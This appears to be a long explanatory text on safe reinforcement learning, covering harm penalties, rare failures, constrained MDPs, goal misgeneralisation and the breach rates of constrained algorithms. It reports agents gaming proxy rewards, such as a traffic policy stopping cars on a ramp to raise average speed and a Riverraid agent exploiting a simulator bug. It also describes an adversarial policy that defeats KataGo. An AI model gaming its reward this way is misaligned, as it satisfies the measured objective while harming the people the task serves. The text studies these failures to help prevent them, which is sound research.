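They also show that the theorem does not generally extend to tasks that permit some risk. At the depot, the coin toss is the best policy under a 1% risk limit. It is optimal only when $c$ = 5, but then every other policy is optimal too, including always taking the yard, which has twice the permitted risk.

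#### Policies that are only near-optimal

The theorem applies to policies that are exactly optimal. In a deterministic environment, a somewhat larger penalty also makes any deterministic policy safe if it is ε-optimal in every state, since a step into unavoidable failure would then put its return more than ε below the optimum. An ε-optimal stochastic policy can still take such a step with a small probability.

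Some algorithms reward this randomness. Soft actor-critic, one of the methods tested on the sepsis benchmark, adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus and $Q$ is the action's value, including later bonuses. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot would take the yard on about 45% of trips if $c = 10$ and about 2% if $c = 100$. A larger $c$ would reduce this share further, but never to zero.

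*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such a bonus, no finite penalty removes the risk entirely, although a large enough penalty brings it as close to zero as desired. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, however, the policy's most likely actions are the same as if unsafe actions were forbidden. An operator who always uses the most likely action would therefore send the robot along the corridor under both penalties. In the paper's experiments, a larger bonus also kept these actions further from danger, which made them safer when random disturbances changed the agent's actions.

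It is still not known whether a finite penalty ensures safety for neural networks in general, because changing the estimated value of an unsafe state also changes the estimates for safe ones. The 2021 paper cites some encouraging evidence from a benchmark of simulated robots, in which methods with penalties found useful policies that met the safety constraints and did better than algorithms designed for constraints.

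Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the result of successful training. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *RECREG* that a recent penalty method makes the optimal policy safe at convergence but gives no explicit guarantee while the agent is still learning.

### Harms that never occur in training

A penalty affects training only if the agent incurs it. Suppose a policy causes a serious accident in 1 in 100,000 runs. The probability that 10,000 training runs contain no such accident is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. If none occurs, a penalty of 200,000 has the same effect on training as a penalty of 0. If operators then use the policy for a million runs, they should expect about ten accidents.

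The other 10% of training attempts overestimate the expected penalty from accidents. With a penalty of 200,000 per accident, the true expected penalty is 2 per run. A single accident in 10,000 runs gives an estimate of 20, ten times too high, which could make the agent avoid a worthwhile route. The average over many training attempts is correct, but no single attempt of this length can give the right figure. The agent would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident.

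Designers can respond by penalising an event that comes before the harm and happens more often. Suppose the robot has a near miss in 1% of runs, and one near miss in 1,000 becomes an accident. Then 10,000 runs contain about 100 near misses, and a penalty of 200 for each gives the correct expected cost of 2 per run. To choose 200, however, the designers need to know how often near misses become accidents. If they use a simulator that produces accidents more often than in reality, they need to know how much more often, so that they can reduce the penalty by the same factor.

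If the simulator leaves out the cause of a harm, no number of runs will reveal it. Skalse and Abate observe that an imperfect simulation can lead designers to underestimate risk. To leave a margin for such errors, they suggest telling the agent to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. An ordinary reward can express this instruction in any one environment, but no single reward does so in every environment. Designers would therefore have to work out which states are close to danger in the environment where they intend to use the policy.

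### The argument that survives

The argument is still a reason to include harm in the reward during training. If designers accept a definite trade-off, the harm occurs often enough in training, and ε is small compared with the penalty, the bound implies that the risk is low. Under the conditions in *Safe Value Functions*, an optimal policy has no risk.

The argument does not make it unnecessary to measure the risk. At first sight, the total could supply this measurement, because $J = T - c\rho$ implies

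$$\rho \le \frac{T_{\max} - J}{c}.$$

With this version, evaluators could measure $J$ in test runs and would not need to know $J^*$ or ε. But if the harm has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run, it will not occur in about 90% of tests with 10,000 runs. The measured total is then just the measured task return, and the calculated limit on the risk may be too low. To measure $J$ accurately, evaluators need enough runs for the harm to occur several times, and with that many runs they can estimate the risk directly by counting the harmful ones.

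## Wrong rewards and unfamiliar situations

Penalties only help against harms that the designers thought of and that occur in training. A policy can therefore score near the optimum in training and still do harm, either because the reward differs from what the designers want (reward misspecification) or because the policy is used in situations that did not occur in training (distribution shift).

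### Proxy rewards

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they train on a proxy, a reward that is easier to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey about language models, calls a proxy misspecified if it doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. The delivery robot's earlier reward table was misspecified in this sense. It listed a collision as 0, although the designers valued it at −100, and so ranked the yard above the corridor.

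A proxy can also reward too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for a step on the way to the goal. Suppose the robot's designers add 0.5 for every step it waits at the depot, because it has to be there before it can deliver anything. With γ = 0.95, waiting forever earns 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10, which is more than the 9.8 for setting off, so the optimal policy never makes a delivery. The designers have confused reward with value. The depot already has a high value because deliveries follow from it, and the extra reward counts that value again.

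### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe in the sense that raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

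Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons, either because one reward is trivial and gives every policy the same return, or because the two rewards are equivalent and rank all policies in the same order.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom avoids this problem as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, but the problem returns if the robot can choose rooms at random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 under the proxy and 1 for the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide about the attic earns an average of only 0.5 under the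 proxy but 1.5 for the owner.

The main theorem generalises this. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set (some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly). Then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on that set are equivalent on it. So a proxy either ranks these policies exactly as the true reward does, gives them all the same value, or is hackable.

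The proof uses the fact that the expected return is a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by the (discounted) number of times the policy takes that action in that state. We can picture each reward function as an arrow in the space of possible visit counts, pointing in the direction in which its return rises fastest. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be two such arrows, scaled to length 1, with an angle θ between them. A small step in the direction $u_1 - u_2$ changes the first return in proportion to $1 - \cos\theta$ and the second in proportion to $\cos\theta - 1$, so unless θ is 0, the first rises and the second falls. In an open set, a small enough step stays inside the set, so the set contains a pair of policies that the two reward functions rank in opposite orders.

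The set of all ε-optimal policies also contains an open set, however small ε is. The theorem therefore still applies even if training is guaranteed to end near the proxy's optimum.

The conditions for an unhackable proxy are less strict for finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues claimed that finite sets always allow a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The delivery robot's two deterministic policies show why this requirement is necessary. Any reward that distinguishes the yard from the corridor ranks them either as the designers do or in reverse, so it is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable.

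Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. A single policy with a low proxy return and an excellent true return is enough to make a pair of reward functions hackable, although training on the proxy would probably never find that policy. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, so experiments are needed to find out how often hacking happens and how severe it is.

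### True reward in more capable policies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments and scored them by a true reward not used in training. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell with size | Sudden change |
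|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID response | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID response | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
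| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic tasks, the policy controls a few automated cars that join a highway from a ramp, among simulated human drivers. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge without disturbing the other cars much. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp never finished their commutes.

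Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behavior a phase transition, and tests of smaller networks may not reveal the problem in larger ones. Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true one.

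These falls happened even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks. A proxy that tracks the true reward in everyday behavior can still fail once a policy optimizes it. However, the researchers built the proxies to be flawed, so the rate of five failures out of nine does not estimate how often designers' rewards fail in practice.

They also tested whether detectors could catch the bad policies without knowing the true reward. Each detector compared a policy's action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted policy. A detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. The best result was 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

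### Staying close to a known policy

One reply is that a policy can only exploit a proxy by behaving in unusual ways, so training should penalise departures from a policy that already behaves acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) develops a theory of when this form of regularisation works. It requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward in the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines the proxy as hackable if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the base policy.

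A proxy reward can correlate well with the true reward and still mislead. In an invented example, a delivery robot's base policy copies human drivers, who choose among three routes, including a shortcut that ruins the parcel. The proxy rewards speed, while the true reward also accounts for the damage.

| Route | Share of base trips | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 50% | 9 | 9 |
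| Main road | 49.9% | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 0.1% | 12 | 0 |

On the drivers' trips, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.77, and the proxy's average error is only 0.012. Yet the policy that maximizes the proxy reward always takes the shortcut and has a true return of 0, compared with 9.49 for the drivers and 10 for the main road. A reward model learned from the drivers' trips could have the same flaw. A low average error on those trips would not prevent this, because training moves the policy to where there is the least data.

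Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the change in true return. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's gain in true return over the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. Let $g_{\text{proxy}}$ be the same quantity for the proxy. Then

$$g_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. In the example, χ² is about 1 for always taking the main road and 999 for always taking the shortcut. The theorem guarantees that the main road improves the true return by at least 0.26 (the actual improvement is 0.51). For the shortcut,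 it allows a loss of up to 11.7, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The team then trained policies on the proxy minus a penalty for distance from the base policy. They compared a penalty on visits with the more common penalty on action probabilities, which measures distance differently, using the KL divergence. The table shows the median true return over five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, action penalty (KL) | Proxy, visit penalty (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
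|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its base policy. The visit penalty prevented this in all four environments, and a similar penalty did so in a fifth test with a language model. The visit penalty also achieved roughly 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The action penalty did little in the glucose task because giving slightly less insulin at each step, a small change in action, eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

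The glucose task also shows that misspecification depends on whose goals count. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the patient's health as the true objective and a reward that emphasises the cost of insulin as the proxy. Pan and colleagues used health as the proxy and the cost-focused reward as the true objective, for a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment.

These results support regularisation as a protection against collapse, with some reservations. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward, which designers often cannot measure. The theorem's recommended strength depends on $r$, so choosing it also requires some knowledge of the true reward. The results also always compare new policies with the base policy, so if the base policy collides in 2% of its runs, a new policy can do equally well on average and collide just as often.

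Another approach is to improve the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as a reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but again only relative to the reference policy.

Learned rewards can also fail when designers reuse them. McKinney, Duan and colleagues write in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that earlier research mostly judged a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. When they used such rewards to train new policies from scratch, they found failures in both small tabular tasks and continuous control. One likely reason is that a new policy passes through states for which the reward model has little data.

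### States that training rarely reaches

A policy can fail in new situations even if its reward is exactly right. Suppose two policies take the same actions except in a set of states that a training run reaches with probability $p$. The other runs are identical under both policies, so their expected returns differ by at most

$$p\,(G_{\max} - G_{\min}),$$

where $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. For the robot that failed only in a state it reached once in 10,000 runs, this limit is 0.001, so training has almost no reason to correct the failure. If half of all runs reach that state in use, the limit becomes 5.

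What the policy does in such states depends on how its network generalises from other states. It may lose its skill, like a robot that gets stuck in an unfamiliar room. It may instead keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) argues that this can be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse states than an incompetent one.

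#### The coin and the end of the level

They demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10, for collecting a coin. During training with PPO, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent reliably reached it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

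The reward was correct throughout. But in the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one was intended.

A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why the score alone can be misleading. The coin often lies on the way, so an agent can get it without looking for it. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

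To find out what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going right. The value function that PPO had learned alongside the policy gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin.

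In another test, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and was then offered a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward alone can't show that this choice was wrong, because nothing in training determined whether color or shape mattered.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. In a maze where the goal was always near the top right corner, though, Langosco and colleagues had to spread it over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the location. This remedy also requires designers to know which feature to vary. The policy in the sepsis benchmark that relied on the previous fluid dose may have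 a similar weakness, but designers cannot vary real patients at will to correct it.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs reach superhuman strength by playing against themselves, and they are rewarded for winning, which is exactly what their designers want them to do. The opponent is part of a program's environment, so an unusual opponent produces a distribution shift.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such opponents for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. The second program learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before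 the capture.

KataGo chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger. The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

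The attacking program loses to human amateurs, so it did not win by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the program's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Without further training, the attacking program also beat other programs, but it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

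Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness before. The weakness can be almost invisible in ordinary games. If one opponent in 1,000 used the attack and won 97% of the time, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

#### Partly successful defences

KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training by starting 0.08% of self-play games from them. The original attack then won none of its 50 games against a network that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network when that network examined 4,096 positions per move.

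Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network design was the cause. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | New attack | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
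|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Different trick, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
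| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, and the separate attacker almost always lost when KataGo searched more. Defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources. However, most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to counter, and the separate attacker had needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim. Training had enabled the program to handle particular rings, but not rings in general.

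Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because an opponent that plays the same way is unlikely to explore such positions. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or with methods that maintain a variety of opponents.

### From simulator to machine

Robots often face a distribution shift as soon as they are deployed, because they were trained in a simulator. *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post on simulation in robotics and control, says that nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be. It describes a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model worked as well as a detailed one. In other cases, a small error in one part of the model can ruin the policy, and designers usually can't tell in advance which part.

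Part of the difficulty is that engineers collect data from a robot while its existing controller keeps it safe. Suppose $x$ is the robot's distance from the center of its lane. Without steering, the distance is multiplied by $a$ at each step. The controller steers back in proportion to the distance, with strength $k$, and the steering has an effect $b$:

$$x_{t+1} = (a - bk)\,x_t$$

If the existing controller uses $k = 1$, the data determine only the difference $a - b$. A robot with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ and one with $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.7$ both halve the distance at each step, so their data look the same. A new policy that steers more gently, with $k = 0.2$, multiplies the distance by 0.9 on the first robot, which returns to the center. On the second, it multiplies the distance by 1.06, and after 50 steps the robot is 18 times as far from the center as at the start. If the simulator uses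 the first pair of values and the real robot has the second, training can produce a policy that drives the real robot off the road even though it was stable in every simulated run.

The most popular remedy is to randomise the simulator. Each training run draws quantities such as friction from a range of plausible values, so the policy has to work across the range. But training optimises the policy for its average reward over that range. Suppose the designers think the yard's collision rate is between 0 and 4%, and each run draws a rate evenly from this range. At the average rate of 2%, the yard is worth 9.8 and the corridor 9.7, so the robot still learns to use the yard. If the real rate is 4%, the yard is worth only 9.6, less than the corridor, and the robot collides twice as often as in training.

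Designers can instead train for the worst case in the range, which here means choosing the corridor. If the yard is perfectly safe, this choice scores 0.3 less per trip. *Reticulating Splines* notes that people dislike such methods because they produce conservative policies. Neither approach helps with anything the simulator leaves out, such as a forklift. Engineers then learn about it from the real machine, correct the simulator and train again.

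Policies can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the game Riverraid for surviving without shooting, and some found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory of reward hacking to such cases and obtains an impossibility result like that of Skalse and colleagues. Restricting training to a finite set of policies does not bring back the guarantee that a safe but imperfect substitute exists.

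### Telling the two failures apart

Misspecification and distribution shift can produce identical behavior. For example, two agents might both run past a coin to the end of a level. The first has misgeneralised, because its designers rewarded collecting the coin. The second agent's designers rewarded reaching the end because the coin was always there in training, so it is doing what it was rewarded for.

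Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy that exploits a misspecified reward still scores highly on it, whereas a policy that has misgeneralised scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Evaluators can therefore distinguish the two by running the policy in the new situation and calculating the stated reward. If the outcome is bad but the stated reward is high, as with the traffic policy that blocked the ramp, the reward needs correcting. If the stated reward is low, as in CoinRun with the moved coin or in KataGo's lost games, the policy has failed to generalise. More varied training may help in that case, but a better reward function would not.

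Whether a score is low depends on the situation. If the best possible return in a new building is 8, a robot that earns 7.9 there has not failed, even if it earned 9.8 before. Evaluators also need a baseline for what a policy would earn by accident, such as the one in CoinRun, which got the coin in 55.50% of levels. When the score is low, watching the runs can show whether the policy has lost its skill or is competently doing something else.

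The test identifies the cause only after someone has noticed that the outcome is bad. The traffic policy looked like a success by its stated reward, so evaluators also had to measure how long people took to get to work.

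## Limits on what a policy may do

When designers can measure an outcome such as commuting time or collisions separately from the reward, they can also limit it separately. If they add a penalty for harm to the reward, they choose the penalty's weight, and the amount of harm depends on training. A limit lets them choose how much harm to allow, and the algorithm has to find the weight that keeps the policy within it.

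### The constrained decision problem

A constrained decision problem adds two things to an MDP: a cost for each state and action, and a limit $d$ on the total. The task is to

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J$ is the expected return of the policy π and $J_c$ is its expected total cost. If a run has a cost of 1 when it reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, $J_c$ is the risk.

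Suppose the delivery robot's operator allows a risk of at most 1%. If the robot takes the yard with probability $q$, its expected return is 9.7 + 0.1$q$ and its risk is 0.02$q$. The limit allows $q$ up to 0.5, so the best policy takes the yard with probability 0.5 and has an expected return of 9.75.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but here neither deterministic policy is optimal, because the yard breaks the limit and the corridor earns only 9.7. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits Eitan Altman's 1999 book with the general result that a finite constrained problem has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to choose at random.

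If the transition probabilities are known and the environment is small, linear programming can find this policy. The unknowns are the shares of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. The return and the cost are weighted sums of these shares, so the limit becomes one more linear inequality. For the robot, the unknowns are the shares of trips through the yard and along the corridor.

### Finding the price of risk

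Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price, written λ (lambda), for each unit of cost above it. For the robot, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$L(q, \lambda) = 9.7 + 0.1q - \lambda\,(0.02q - 0.01).$$

The yard route yields 0.1 more reward than the corridor, but its expected penalty is 0.02λ higher, so the two routes tie at λ = 5. The robot always takes the yard if λ is below 5 and the corridor if λ is above 5.

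The multiplier λ can also be chosen to recover the best return under the 1% limit. If the robot uses the best policy for each λ, $L$ is 9.8 − 0.01λ below the tie at λ = 5 and 9.7 + 0.01λ above it. The minimum of $L$ is therefore 9.75, which equals the best return under the limit. This equality is called strong duality. It allows an algorithm to search for the right λ instead of handling the limit directly.

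A learner that doesn't know the probabilities can search by trial and error:

1. Train the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure the policy's average cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit, and lower it (though never below 0) if the cost is below the limit.
4. Repeat with the new price.

The third step usually changes λ by $\alpha(J_c - d)$, where α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α = 100 and λ starts at 0.5. The robot goes through the yard, where its risk is 0.01 above the limit, so λ rises by 1 each round. After five rounds λ is 5.5, and the robot switches to the corridor. Its risk there is 0.01 below the limit, so λ falls to 4.5 and the robot returns to the yard. It then keeps alternating between the two routes.

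Averaged over many rounds, this robot earns 9.75 with a risk of 1%. But the operator receives the policy from a single round, which has either twice the permitted risk or none. Practical versions such as PPO-Lagrangian reduce these swings by changing the policy gradually. One variant, PID-Lagrangian, overshoots less because it also adjusts the penalty on risk according to how fast the risk is changing.

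### Averages, probabilities and single runs

Choosing the route by coin toss meets the limit only on average. Each trip through the yard still carries a 2% risk, and the trips along the corridor do not make a pedestrian in the yard any safer. The best policy therefore depends on whether the limit applies to the average over all trips or to each trip.

| Limit | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
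| None | Yard | 9.8 |
| Risk of at most 1% over all runs | Coin toss | 9.75 |
| Risk of at most 1% on each trip, once the robot has chosen its route | Corridor | 9.7 |
| No collision in any run | Corridor | 9.7 |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of limit. The most common one caps the expected total cost. Others cap the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state, or require the cost to stay within a limit in every run or at every step.

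For the robot, a cap on the average number of collisions and a cap on their probability are the same, because a collision ends the run. In longer tasks they differ. Every run with an unsafe visit has at least one, so

$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe visit}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe visits}].$$

A cap on the average is therefore also a cap on the probability, though it can be much stricter than necessary. In the forklift example with 100 trips a day, the robot averaged 2 collisions a day but collided on only 10% of days. An operator who tolerates collisions on 10% of days could accept this robot. Capping the average at 0.1 collisions a day would guarantee collisions on at most 10% of days, but the robot would have to cut its average by a factor of 20 to meet that cap.

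When the cap is above 1, the inequality gives no useful limit on the probability. Many benchmarks cap the average cost at 25 per run. A policy with a cost of 25 in every run just meets this cap, and so does one with a cost of 250 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest.

Averaging over time has a similar drawback. A car, for example, has to keep a safe distance at all times, because a good average distance does not prevent a collision at a single step (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026, *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*).

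#### Why a limit of zero is hard to learn

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive limit suits quantities like wear or battery use, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. The limit $d$ can be set to 0 to rule out such failure, but existing algorithms then often produce policies that do not complete the task.

The reason is easiest to see in the yard with a second junction, where one turn leads to a delivery worth 10 and the other to a collision. The best policy that never collides enters the yard and always turns the right way. A robot that still turns at random can reduce its collisions either by turning better or by staying out of the yard. Whenever the cost is above the limit, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a widely used algorithm, reduces it as fast as possible without regard to the reward. In an example with the same structure, Wagner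 and colleagues show that a policy trained with CPO never enters the equivalent of the yard more often than it did at the start of training.

Their own algorithm requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in cost, which leaves room to improve the reward. They prove that in finite environments where zero cost is possible, an idealised version reaches it, along with the highest return possible at zero cost. The practical version, which uses gradients and neural networks, has only local guarantees.

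### How often algorithms breach their limits

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven algorithms for constrained problems, and ordinary PPO for comparison, on eight simulated robot tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. In one task, the robot has to reach a series of goals without crossing hazard zones. In another, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. They trained each algorithm for 500 million steps, normally with ten training runs for each of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and called the result safe if the average cost was below 25 per test run.

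| Algorithm | Treatment of cost | Settings within the limit (of 24) | Settings with the highest safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 23 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a price, with damping | 19 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty after breaches | 17 | 8 |
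| FOCOPS | Bounds the cost of each small policy update | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 14 | 3 |

Together, the seven constrained algorithms breached the limit in 57 of 168 cases, about a third. PPO-Lagrangian breached it only once but rarely had the best return. P3O and FOCOPS had the highest returns when they stayed within the limit, but they breached it more often than PPO-Lagrangian.

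Theoretical guarantees did not predict these results. According to the overview by Wachi and colleagues, only two of the algorithms in the table, CRPO and Sauté, have a proof of safety after convergence. These two met the limit less often than the other four algorithms designed to enforce a limit. Such a proof evidently guarantees little about a network trained for a fixed number of steps.

The returns also depend on tuning. On a block-pushing task, a smaller clipping range for PPO raised the returns of three algorithms from 25–34 to about 81. The costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS were less sensitive to tuning and stayed close to the limit under most settings.

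Similar breaches occurred in other recent experiments on Safety Gymnasium, an older and widely used set of tasks. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two established algorithms, PCPO and IPO, earned high returns on navigation tasks but failed to find a policy within the cost limit of 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a fixed penalty on a task in which a simulated car has to press buttons. Depending on the size of the penalty, the car either exceeded the cost limit or earned very little reward.

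### Harm during learning

A policy that meets its limit at the end of training may have exceeded it many times during training. Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this with cliff walking. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between the two corners are a cliff. Every step has a reward of −1, except that stepping over the edge has a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start. While it learns, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time.

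Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge and takes 13 steps. Its update assumes that the agent will take the best action at the next step, so the danger of a random step does not lower its estimates. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the value of the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

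Near the edge of the cliff, $a'$ is sometimes a random step over it. This lowers SARSA's estimates for the cells beside the cliff, so SARSA learns a longer path further away.

Eleven of the 13 steps on the shortest path begin next to the cliff. On each of these 11 steps, the agent goes over the edge with probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 2.5%, so it falls on about 24% of attempts (1 − 0.975¹¹). Q-learning therefore earns less reward than SARSA during training, although its learned policy would be optimal and the agent would never fall if it stopped exploring. If exploration gradually ends, both algorithms converge on the shortest path.

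SARSA is safer here only after it has learned where the cliff is, and it learns this by falling off. Results from Tomilin and colleagues show the same problem on a larger scale. They tracked four of their algorithms during training on the easiest level. On a task where a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit, all four met the cost limit by the end of training, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it along the way. P3O learned fastest on average, but it also exceeded the limit by the most on all but one of the tasks where any of the four exceeded it.

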